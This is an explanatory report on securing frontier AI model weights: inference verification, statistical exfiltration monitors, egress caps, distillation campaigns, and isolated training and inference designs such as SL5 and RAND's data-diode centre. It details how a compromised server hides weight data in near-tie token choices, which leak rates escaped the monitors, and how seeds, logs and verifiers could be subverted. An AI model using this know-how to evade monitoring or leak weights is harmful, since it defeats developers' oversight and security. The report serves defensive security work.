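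Whether the check is usable depends on which rate is right. If false flags are independent, a 500-token answer has a 5 percent chance of containing at least one at the lower rate of 0.01 percent, and a 99 percent chance at the higher rate. Even the lower rate would produce 100 million false flags per trillion tokens checked. The lower rate is also a rough estimate, because it corresponds to only 25 of the roughly 250,000 tokens in a test.

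### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

How much a slowdown helps depends on the speed at which the theft would otherwise run. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **Fast theft** is over before anyone can react. For example, 10,000 servers might each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights at the same time.
- **Intermediate theft** takes days or weeks, so the developer's security staff have time to notice it and step in.
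- **Slow theft** takes months or years, and the model may have lost much of its value by the time the thief has all of it.

With the check in place, a thief must either leak data quickly, with a high risk of detection, or leak it slowly enough to stay within the normal variation in honest output. But if the developer checks answers only after sending them, a fast theft may succeed even though the check detects it. The developer could instead hold each answer until the verifier approves it, and have the server write a new one if the verifier rejects it. That would require checking every answer and would delay every customer.

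### Adding up weak evidence

A patient thief can make each deviation look like ordinary rounding noise, so the developer has to combine evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built a monitor that combines evidence this way and can run indefinitely without increasing the risk of false alarms.

For each answer, the monitor records whether there was any mismatch at all. It also records whether there was a mismatch where the winning token led the runner-up by more than a set margin, using six margins of increasing size. Rounding rarely overturns a wide lead, so a mismatch there is stronger evidence. Each of these seven tests has a running score that starts at 1, and after every answer the monitor multiplies it by

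1 + λ(A − q)

where

- A is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 if it did not
- q is a cautiously high estimate of how often honest answers contain one
- λ is how strongly the monitor reacts, which it sets from earlier answers only.

The monitor averages the seven scores and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. Honest traffic cannot raise any of the scores on average, so by a theorem in probability, the chance that it ever triggers the alarm is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 0.5 percent for the chance that q is too low brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs.

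The researchers tested it on four open models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. For each setting, they drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers from a pool of test answers. When the attacker could not see the seed, the monitor flagged every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. This attacker doesn't know which token should be chosen, so some of the deviations fall where that token leads by a wide margin.

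An attacker who knew the seed could keep to near-ties and did much better. The table shows the share of streams that the monitor flagged within 250 answers, with the amount of hidden data per token in brackets.

| Model | Lowest leak rate | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007 bits) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
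| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The monitor did badly on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which are mixture-of-experts models and send each token through only some of their parts. About 1.7 percent of their honest tokens mismatched, against roughly 0.5 percent for the other two models, which made the attacker harder to detect. Many of the largest models use this design, so the monitor may also do badly on them, although Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

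A whole theft might still be detected despite the zeros in the table. In the test of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 250 answers contained about 70,000 tokens, enough to leak some 260 bytes at the highest rate. Leaking a terabyte would take almost four billion times as much text. A developer could also estimate the honest rates from millions of answers instead of the 125 used here, and count the mismatches in each answer instead of noting only whether there were any. Both changes should help, unless the thief can stay within the honest rate on every measure.

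For comparison, the researchers applied the earlier rule from 2025 and raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. This produced alarms on at least 98 percent of honest streams and on none of the streams from the attacker who couldn't see the seed. The false alarms are partly due to the researchers' choice of threshold, which Rinberg and colleagues had left to developers. A stream of 250 answers has roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would produce several flags. The missed attacks are more troubling. The attacker kept to tokens that the model ranked highly, which the rule classifies as "suspicious" at worst.

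### How many tokens a theft would take

The highest rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B was about 0.03 bits per token. As a rough estimate, the thief would need about 267 trillion tokens at that rate to steal a one-terabyte model, which contains 8 trillion bits. In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika thought the weights could be compressed at most sixteenfold with little loss. That would cut the total to about 17 trillion tokens.

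The next table converts those totals into time. Its mass-market figures assume a service that generates 30 trillion tokens a day from ten sites, which is the earlier estimate for Google scaled up to December 2026.

| Text that carries stolen data | Tokens per day | No compression | Sixteenfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything 10,000 employees receive from an internal model | 10 billion | 73 years | 4.6 years |
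| 0.2 percent of a mass-market service | 60 billion | 12 years | 9 months |
| Everything from one of its ten sites | 3 trillion | 3 months | 6 days |
| Everything from all ten sites | 30 trillion | 9 days | 13 hours |

Cankaya and colleagues calculated that a one-terabyte model could leak in under three days from a single cluster of 200,000 AI chips running at full capacity. They used a rate of 0.1 bits per token, their reading of the 2025 result. They called this estimate a worst case because it assumes that the attacker controls every answer.

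The bottom two rows are also unlikely because the thief must receive the text. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 60 billion tokens a day would cost $600,000 a day, and a customer that large would attract attention. Buying 17 trillion tokens would cost about $170 million, close to RAND's figure for training Gemini Ultra. Buying 267 trillion would cost $2.7 billion, well above the $1 billion that RAND allows for a top-priority state operation. A thief who could avoid the bills or intercept other customers' answers would not face these costs, so the check works best with identity checks and limits on each account.

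A thief could send out a small secret long before a monitor had gathered much evidence. At the same rate, a 32-byte encryption key needs only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens.

### What the verifier depends on

The verification server needs its own complete copy of the weights to recompute answers, and that copy could also be stolen. It is much easier to isolate than the copies that serve customers, because the verifier doesn't have to respond within seconds and sends out little more than verdicts. Rinberg and colleagues suggest tightly capping the verifier's outgoing data, and say it could even sit behind something close to an air gap. They also suggest having a separate team run it with separate software. If the same administrators or update system control both the verifier and the customer-facing servers, an intruder who takes over those servers may also be able to take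 over the verifier and make it approve everything.

The log needs similar protection. If the compromised server writes its own log, it can record the answer the model should have given and send the customer something else. The gateway that keeps the log must therefore be outside the intruder's control and record exactly what is sent to the customer.

An attacker must not be able to choose the seed, because the choice could carry hidden data while every token passed the check. Ideally, the attacker would not know the seed either. The 0.5 percent limit holds even if the attacker knows it, but the quick detection after 6 to 14 answers requires it to be secret. Keeping it secret requires a separate, protected component that either picks the tokens or reveals the random numbers only after the server has committed itself. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume the seed would stay secret if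 an attacker fully took over the server, so a developer worried about state attackers should plan for the weaker results in the table.

Their guarantee against false alarms also requires the developer to measure normal noise when they know the server is uncompromised. If an intruder is already there during this measurement, the monitor will treat the leak as normal. The developer has to measure again after changing the model, chips or serving software, and perhaps when customers start asking different kinds of questions.

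No model in either study had more than about 32 billion weights, while a frontier model may have trillions. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also ran one request at a time, although changes in the number of simultaneous requests are the most common source of rounding noise on a real server. Neither study tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up serving in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would let a thief hide more data in the served text. Nothing suggests that the method fails on larger systems, but a developer would have to measure the leak on its own servers before relying on a figure like 200-fold.

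### Removing the noise

Since the thief relies on rounding differences to avoid detection, a developer could try to eliminate them, for example by making the chips add numbers in the same order however many requests they are handling. An early version of this approach slowed serving by about 20 percent, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported very little slowdown with its own software.

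Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that this may not be necessary. On the same type of chip, with the same software and the same number of simultaneous requests, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, except in a few routines for models in compressed number formats. If a server recorded those conditions, a verifier could reproduce its rounding exactly and treat any mismatch as a failure. Cankaya also reproduced the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips in software on an ordinary processor, so the verifier might not need identical hardware. The only complete model in that test had 4 billion weights.

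*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) applies the same principle to agreements on the use of AI computing. The better an inspector can predict a machine's output from its permitted work, the less information the operator can hide in that output, and with perfect prediction the operator could hide none in the choice of words.

Even then, a compromised server could signal through the timing of its answers or by staging failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that staged failures could leak about 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips without exceeding the normal failure rate. That is enough to leak an encryption key in about six hours, though a terabyte would take more than 20 million years.

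## What isolating training protects on its own

Egress limits and inference verification reduce the risk on machines that stay connected to customers. A developer who uses them still has to decide whether to isolate the training cluster too. How much that helps depends on how much of the theft risk comes from training and how much from serving, and nobody outside the companies has good numbers for this. IAPS notes that most AI companies don't have to report security incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023. The calculations below therefore use invented probabilities, which can help identify the facts that matter but can't be used to estimate how likely a theft is.

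### A simple calculation

Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance of stealing a model's weights from a connected training cluster, and a 30 percent chance of stealing them from the serving fleet during a year of service. Suppose also that the two risks are independent, and that isolating either side cuts its risk by 90 percent. If neither side is isolated, the chance that the thief gets a copy is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37 percent. Isolating only the training cluster lowers it to 31 percent, isolating only the serving fleet lowers it to 13 percent, and isolating both lowers it to 4 percent.

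Isolating training lowers the risk of theft from the training cluster by nine points but the total risk by only six, because in three cases out of ten the thief would have got the weights from the serving fleet anyway. The reduction in total risk is larger when the serving fleet is harder to steal from, and is almost nine points if that fleet is already isolated.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the first row, the 30 percent is the combined risk from ten serving sites, each with an independent risk of about 3.5 percent.

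| Assumption | Neither isolated | Only training | Only serving | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sites, one year of service | 37% | 31% | 13% | 4% |
| The same, but any attack that defeats the safer side also defeats the other | 30% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Twenty sites, one year | 56% | 51% | 15% | 6% |
| One site, one year | 13% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Ten sites, three months | 18% | 9% | 11% | 2% |
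| Never released, with a 6 percent risk from internal use | 15% | 7% | 11% | 2% |

If isolation cuts the risks from training and serving by the same factor, isolating the riskier side removes more risk. That side is the serving fleet for a widely sold model, but it can be the training cluster for a model that runs at one site, stays in service briefly or never leaves the company.

A tenfold cut in risk is probably too optimistic for serving machines, which have to keep exchanging text with someone. But serving carries so much more risk than training in the first row that a smaller cut would still help more than perfect training security. Halving the serving risk to 15 percent would lower the total to about 24 percent, while eliminating the training risk would lower it only to 30 percent.

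Real breaches fall somewhere between fully independent and fully linked. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, describes one likely link. Operators control, update and repair a cluster's machines through a set of management systems, and an intruder who takes over those systems can spread across the whole cluster. If the same systems manage both the training cluster and the serving fleet, one break-in can reach both. Isolating the training cluster cuts that link. It does not protect the model already on sale, as the second row shows, but it stops an intruder in the serving fleet from reaching the model the developer is training next.

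### What a few months are worth

The calculation so far counts every theft the same, but a copy stolen on the day a model is finished is worth much more than one stolen just before its successor appears. A rough measure of a copy's value is how many months the thief would otherwise have to wait for an equally good model. That wait is at most the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download.

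Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about three months to ten. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its index of general ability. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October.

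Some of these figures may make the open models look better than they are, because a developer can train a model for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

With a four-month lag, a thief who steals the weights on release day gains four months. A defence that delays the theft by three months cuts that gain to one month, removing three quarters of the theft's value. With a nine-month lag, the same delay removes a third. These lags are measured from a model's public release, so if the developer first uses the model internally for two months, a copy stolen at the end of training is worth two months more.

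We can combine the lag with the earlier probabilities to calculate how many months a rival can expect to gain by theft. We write G for the lag in months and spread the 30 percent serving risk evenly over the year, at about 3 percent a month. For simplicity, we assume that the developer starts serving the model the day training ends, and that any theft from the training cluster happens that day.

- Theft from training gains the rival the whole lag, with a 10 percent chance, so the expected gain is 0.10 × G.
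- Theft from serving can happen at any time during the lag and gains half of it on average, so the expected gain is 0.03 × G × G/2.

| Lag | Neither isolated | Only training | Only serving | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.64 months | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 7 months | 1.44 months | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 12 months | 3.36 months | 2.28 | 1.42 | 0.34 |

With a lag of four months, isolating training does more good than isolating serving, even though the thief is three times as likely to succeed against the serving fleet over the year. This is because most thefts from the serving fleet come too late to benefit the thief. The two measures are equally useful at a lag of just under seven months, and current estimates of the lag fall on both sides of that. So serving isn't necessarily the more urgent place to isolate just because most of the risk of theft is there.

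The break-even point depends on the invented inputs. The calculation overstates the value of what a thief would usually find in a training cluster, because the model there is usually unfinished. But it may understate the value of a stolen model that speeds up the rival's own research, which could gain the rival more than the lag, especially if the copy is stolen early.

### What stays behind in the cluster

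A frontier developer usually trains its next model while serving the current one. A thief who breaks into a connected training cluster may find a nearly finished version of the next model, which no customer can use yet, rather than the current model they would get from the serving fleet.

FAI finds that common security standards do not protect checkpoints well enough. Once a model is on connected serving machines, isolating its old checkpoints achieves little, because a thief would rather have the finished version. But serving the current model does not expose checkpoints of the next one, so isolation still protects those unless the developer uses connected machines to generate the trial answers for reinforcement learning.

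Developers may also keep versions of a model from before its safety training, the stage that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Serving the finished model from connected machines undoes most of the benefit of isolating these versions. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk, that anyone who has stolen a model's weights can remove its safety training with some further training, though far less than it took to build the model. A thief can escape separate filters, like those that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, without any further training.

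Serving machines need neither the training code nor the training data, so connected serving does not expose them. The people who write the code are a bigger problem because they know how the training methods work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing that knowledge into compartments so that few people or systems have all of it. Protecting it from the most capable states could require restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. An air gap around a training cluster would not have stopped the engineer Thiergart mentioned, who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

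An air gap protects code well only if researchers also write and discuss it inside the isolated environment. If they write it on connected laptops with a coding agent, a thief can steal it from those laptops. Training data is easier to protect because it is bulky and staff rarely need to take it home.

Isolating training also protects the model from tampering, and most of this protection remains even if the developer serves the model on connected machines. An intruder who alters the training run damages the master copy of the weights, and the developer may have no clean version to compare it with. If an intruder instead alters the weights on a serving machine, the developer can compare them with the master copy and replace them.

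An air gap does not protect a training cluster from harmful data that staff import themselves. Many developers train on customers' conversations or contractors' ratings, and an attacker who can send messages to the public service could plant harmful examples in those conversations. The developer has to screen this material before importing it, however well isolated the cluster is.

Thiergart argued that sabotage will become more tempting as the gap between rivals narrows. If two countries are both close to automating AI research, a hidden fault that delays one of them by a few weeks might decide which does so first. Preventing sabotage would be a reason to isolate training even for a developer who planned to publish the weights.

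### Copying through the answers

Neither kind of isolation stops a rival from learning from the answers that customers receive. An early worry was that someone could use those answers to work out the model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 in queries. They used the numerical scores that the public interface revealed for possible next tokens. A model computes those scores by multiplying a short list of internal numbers by its last layer, so anyone who collects enough scores can solve for the layer, apart from some ambiguity about how its numbers are arranged. The attack did not recover the other layers, and OpenAI restricted access to the scores.

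Since then, distillation has become the main way to copy a model through its interface. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft researchers noticed people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's interface. In February 2026, three American developers described such campaigns within two weeks. OpenAI told Congress that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees were getting around its access restrictions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

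Anthropic reported far larger numbers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added campaigns by seven companies. The table shows the minimum number of exchanges where Anthropic gave one.

| Company | Disclosed in February 2026 | Disclosed in September 2026 |
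|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had earlier told American lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, an average of about 640,000 a day. Either the campaign grew severalfold over the next eight weeks, or Anthropic had at first missed a large part of it.

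Not all of these exchanges became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their models' work. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its research software. The totals are therefore a better measure of unauthorised use than of how much ability the companies copied. Just Security notes that the benefit of a campaign is hard to judge from outside, and it probably varies with the ability the company is trying to copy.

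In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the stronger claim that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and made their development much faster and cheaper. They also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The agencies may have intelligence that they cannot publish, but the dates in part of their account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and R1 came out in January 2025. Three developers support the general finding that distillation is widespread, but there is much less support for the claim that it is the core of these companies' work.

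A distilled copy is worth less than stolen weights for several reasons:

- The rival needs a capable model of its own to train, and has to spend time and computing power on training it.
- The copy learns what the rival asked about, plus whatever carries over to other subjects. Google's analysts write of cloning "select" abilities.
- The original developer can interfere. Anthropic bans accounts, blocks suspicious requests and shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training. A developer can't do any of this to a stolen copy.
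- Distillation reaches only models that the rival can query. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are closed to the general public.

Someone with the stolen weights could also distil from them, with the full reasoning visible and no limit on questions. Distillation does have a practical advantage for a rival, who can choose a model size that suits its own chips, while a stolen frontier model may need more hardware than the rival has.

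Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges it learns from contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Restricting access to Mythos 5 protects less than it appears to, because Fable 5 has the same weights and is on general sale. Fable's filters led Z.ai to give up trying to copy its hacking ability and turn to other models with weaker safeguards. But a rival can still learn from Fable's answers on any subject the filters allow.

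An egress limit would let all of these exchanges pass, and inference verification would confirm that they were genuine. Google's analysts wrote that they had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups they tracked in 2025, but that attempts to copy models through their interfaces were frequent. The lack of observed attacks is weak evidence that nobody is trying to steal weights, because a careful state operation might go undetected. The frequent copying attempts are better evidence that many rivals get enough from the models' answers to keep querying them.

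If rivals can follow a released model closely through distillation, by learning from its answers, stealing its weights gives a thief only the few months' lead that remains. A short lag favours isolating training, as the four-month calculation showed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Before the release, MiniMax could have learned from the model only through a leak or a break-in. Secrecy therefore protects the most in the weeks before a launch, when an isolated cluster could also hold the only copies.

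### Which to secure first

The strongest practical argument for starting with training is that isolation takes a long time to build. IAPS found that security features are simpler and cheaper to include in a new data centre than to add to a finished one, and that some cannot be added later at all. Thiergart said in May 2025 that work on SL5 was probably about three years late, and that SL5, unlike the lower levels, would need cooperation between industry and government. A developer who waits until the threat is obvious may have to train its most valuable model in a building not designed for isolation.

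Training is also easier to isolate than inference, because it can happen at a few sites owned by one company and customers don't have to approve the arrangements. FAI limited its study to data centres of this kind because the problem becomes "fractal" once it includes other owners, other hardware and inference. Staff who learn to move software across an air gap, screen incoming material and work without remote access could later apply the same habits at inference sites.

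One argument for securing serving first is that thieves could steal existing models today. A developer that begins planning an isolated cluster now will probably release several models from connected machines before the cluster opens, but it can tighten an egress limit or remove an unneeded copy of the weights much sooner. For a widely sold model with a long lead over its rivals, such measures also remove more of the risk than a perfect training cluster would.

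Habits from training may not carry over to inference as well as their supporters hope, either, because an isolated training cluster doesn't have to respond to millions of outside users within seconds. In 2025, Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. RAND has since concluded that it can, with limited connectivity, but most of today's customers don't use such a service.

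These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the two measures need different resources. Isolated training mostly needs decisions about buildings, networks and hardware, which a developer has to make years ahead. Better protection for connected serving mostly needs security staff's attention now. A developer planning a new training centre should therefore design the isolation in from the start, while its security team works on the machines that already hold weights. If the developer can afford only one, the choice should depend on how far behind its rivals are and how many places will run the model. A company with close rivals and a long period of internal use before each launch has good reason to choose isolated training.

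That company would also have to keep its early internal use of a new model inside the isolated network. Otherwise the isolated cluster would not protect the model during the months when a stolen copy is worth the most.

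## Designs for isolated inference

If a developer keeps a new model inside an isolated network, its staff have to use the model there too. The network needs inference machines and a way to send them questions and get answers back. In the draft SL5 standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues set out one design for a developer's own staff. In August, RAND proposed the secure inference data centre for outside users who can accept a very limited connection. American government agencies already run commercial models on classified networks, but they built those networks to protect their own secrets, not a developer's weights.

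| | Draft SL5 network | RAND's secure inference data centre | Existing classified deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attacker | The most capable states, including their insiders | The most capable states | Spies looking for government secrets |
| Users | The developer's staff and research agents | National security and emergency agencies, pilot projects | Government staff with security clearances |
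| Connection | None to outside networks, and a capped link out of each weight enclave | One-way links | A classified network without internet access |
| Maturity | Version 0.1 of a partial standard | A design that still needs a prototype | In use since about the end of 2024 |

### Two networks, one inside the other

The outer part of the SL5 design, called the SL5 network, is not connected to any outside network. It can span several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and data centres elsewhere, with encrypted lines between them. The SL5 network contains the weight enclaves, which hold every system that handles a protected model's weights, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or research into the model's inner workings. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network line may directly connect two enclaves.

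A finished model therefore travels on encrypted disks from a training enclave to an inference enclave at another site. Two authorised people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be from the small group of weight custodians.

Inside an enclave, machines run only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and the AI chips check the signatures. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. This is awkward for researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they usually choose each experiment based on the result of the last one, and they would have to get each new program tested and signed before running it.

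The outer network has looser rules. People and models can run code there that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as it runs on a confined machine with few privileges. When a model works as a research agent, it writes experiments inside the enclave and a machine outside runs them, so unreviewed code never runs on a machine that holds the protected weights.

All equipment, including the terminals, sits in shielded rooms modelled on those American intelligence agencies use for secret work. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, which rules out video calls. Because an attacker can sometimes recover data from the faint signals that computers give off, the racks that run protected models have extra shielding that cuts radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

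### One request, there and back

Suppose a researcher in the San Francisco office asks an unreleased model to design an experiment.

1. The researcher enters a shielded room through a pair of interlocking doors and types the question at a wired terminal.
2. At the edge of the building, two devices from different manufacturers encrypt the question one after the other, so a flaw in one company's product does not expose it. Matching devices decrypt it at the data centre.
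3. The question reaches the boundary of the weight enclave, which accepts requests to the model but gives no access to the files behind it.
4. Signed software passes the question to the chips that hold the weights, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer.
5. Software inside the enclave removes the reasoning. The answer then leaves through hardware that limits how much data can pass.
6. The answer returns to the terminal over the encrypted line. If it contains code, a confined machine in the outer network runs the code and sends the results back to the model.

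The cap applies only to data leaving the enclave, so the researcher can send the model long documents and large sets of results. Anything from outside, such as a code library or a scientific paper, first goes to a staging area, where software scans for content that could manipulate or poison a model and people review what it flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

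The first two steps may be harder than they look. Only weight custodians, who hold the highest of five clearance levels, may enter a shielded room unescorted. A custodian must escort everyone else continuously, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Taken literally, these rules would require a company with hundreds of researchers to clear most of them as custodians or pay custodians to sit with them all day.

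The line from San Francisco is also a problem. Thiergart and colleagues' summary recommends hardened, alarmed conduits for nearby connections, but their detailed rule requires them for all enclave traffic that leaves a shielded area, even when it is encrypted. If the model's answers count as enclave traffic, the company would need such a conduit all the way to a data centre that may be in another state. The draft also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance lines against the most capable nation-states. If nobody can, the researchers may have to work in the same building as the enclave.

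### How low the cap would have to be

Thiergart and colleagues want the cap on outgoing data to prevent theft of the weights even if nobody notices the attempt, but they do not give a figure. They leave each developer to calculate the cap from the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and list its value among their open questions.

As a rough estimate from the earlier examples, a model with a trillion weights might fit into 144 gigabytes after heavy compression. With a cap of about 130 megabytes a day, or roughly 66 million tokens, a thief using the whole cap would need three years to steal it. Shared among 10,000 employees, that cap allows each person 6,600 tokens a day, or about ten pages of text. The earlier example of internal use allowed a million tokens per person, about 150 times as much.

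A developer that expected the model to be obsolete after a year could triple the cap. A developer that trusted its staff to notice a theft within weeks could raise it much further, but the cap would no longer be enough on its own. At 130 megabytes a day, the developer would need about 42 years to send its own two-terabyte model to another site over the link, so the design needs disks for that transfer.

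Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to get more use out of a low cap. The simplest is to put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. Another is to send out only a summary. If staff test a model on 10,000 problems, for example, they may need only the score and a few of the answers.

Removing the model's reasoning could reduce the outgoing data more, by a factor of ten if nine tokens in ten are reasoning. But staff in the outer network then couldn't read the reasoning to find out why an answer went wrong, so someone would have to examine it inside the enclave with signed tools.

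The most unusual suggestion is to have the protected model write only a high-level plan for an experiment and let weaker models in the outer network carry it out. A plan of 1,000 tokens might replace 50,000 tokens of code. If the reasoning also stays inside, coding work would use 500 times less of the cap, which would more than close the 150-fold gap. These ratios are invented, though. The weaker models will also make mistakes that the protected model would avoid, but it can receive the results and correct the plan because incoming data is not capped.

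Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would need other controls if the model were not much larger than the output staff need from it.

### No way in for customers

The draft adapts security controls from NIST. One requires an organisation to put publicly accessible systems on a separate part of its network. Thiergart and colleagues mark that requirement as not applicable because the SL5 network contains no such systems. Customers on the internet cannot reach a protected model, even through a gateway. To sell the model online, a developer has to put a copy on machines outside the SL5 network, and the objection to isolated training then applies to that copy.

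The design makes more sense for a company that sells one model and keeps a better one for internal use. Each developer decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, so it could serve weaker models from ordinary data centres. Anthropic's use of Model 2 roughly fits this pattern, although nothing suggests that Model 2 ran behind an air gap. A developer whose best model is also its main product would have to choose between meeting the standard and serving that model to customers.

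The draft alone is not enough to build an SL5 network, even for internal use. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most of the rest to existing government rules for secret data. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and are unsure whether chips with the necessary protections will be available in time.

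Thiergart and colleagues also note that a private company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can, so it may need the government's help to keep out foreign agents. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its shielded rooms, and they question how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation.

The task force behind the draft wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute, which hosts the task force, thinks SL5 will probably arrive too late on the current path, after AI can automate AI research.

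### A building that only answers questions

RAND's secure inference data centre has a much narrower purpose than the SL5 network. It only runs trained models, so it doesn't need training software, a research environment or machines for experiments. Its designers can therefore leave out much of what makes an ordinary data centre hard to defend.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe how one might develop such a design. They used a safety engineering method that starts with the losses an organisation cannot accept, rather than a list of possible attacks. They listed the steps an AI data centre performs and cut every step and feature the centre could do without. Then they worked out what each remaining part must never do.

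Comer and Young ended up with a service that works intermittently and may be slow to answer. It uses custom-built equipment and fixed software, and has no networking. Few people work on site, and few physical goods enter. They found this design more promising than adding controls to a general-purpose data centre. Comer works at RAND, whose facility has very similar restrictions, although the presenters do not connect their work to it.

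RAND's design divides the facility into separate zones, so an intruder who breaks into the zone that handles incoming questions does not automatically reach the weights. It also uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and controls what passes between zones with formally verified protocols. A formally verified protocol has been mathematically proven to follow its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. These proofs take a lot of work, which is another reason to keep the system small.

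### Two one-way links

A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. Since the receiving end has no light source, no software fault or stolen password can make it send anything back. On the internet, the receiver usually confirms what has arrived, and the sender resends whatever got lost. The receiving end of a diode can't send confirmations, so the sender adds extra data that the receiver can use to repair gaps.

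Answering questions from outside takes two diodes, one pointing in and one pointing out. In a simple arrangement, a request would travel like this:

1. A machine outside the facility puts the question into a fixed format, gives it a number and sends it through the inward diode.
2. A receiving zone checks the format and length and discards anything that does not fit.
3. The zone that holds the weights produces an answer.
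4. An exit zone checks the answer's format and size and sends it through the outward diode.
5. A second outside machine uses the number to match the answer to the question and delivers it to the user.

An attacker who takes over the first outside machine can send data in but gets no reply from the inward link, which rules out an ordinary remote login and makes it hard to probe the facility for weaknesses. An attacker who takes over the second machine can read the answers but cannot send anything in through it.

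However, the two diodes together form a loop. If an attacker had planted a malicious program next to the weights, for example by tampering with a chip before delivery, they could send it instructions hidden in questions and receive pieces of the weights hidden in the answers. The diodes would carry both, because they restrict only the direction of data, not its content. The checks between zones would catch anything in the wrong format, but a formal proof covers only the properties that engineers specified, and a correctly formatted answer can still hide data in its choice of words. Inference verification would help against this kind of leak.

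A slow outward diode would also help. A hypothetical link running at 9,600 bits per second could carry 104 megabytes a day. A thief using all of it would need 3.8 years to extract the 144-gigabyte file and 53 years for the full two terabytes. The same link could deliver about 100,000 answers of 500 tokens a day, which would be more than enough for an emergency agency but far too few for a public chatbot.

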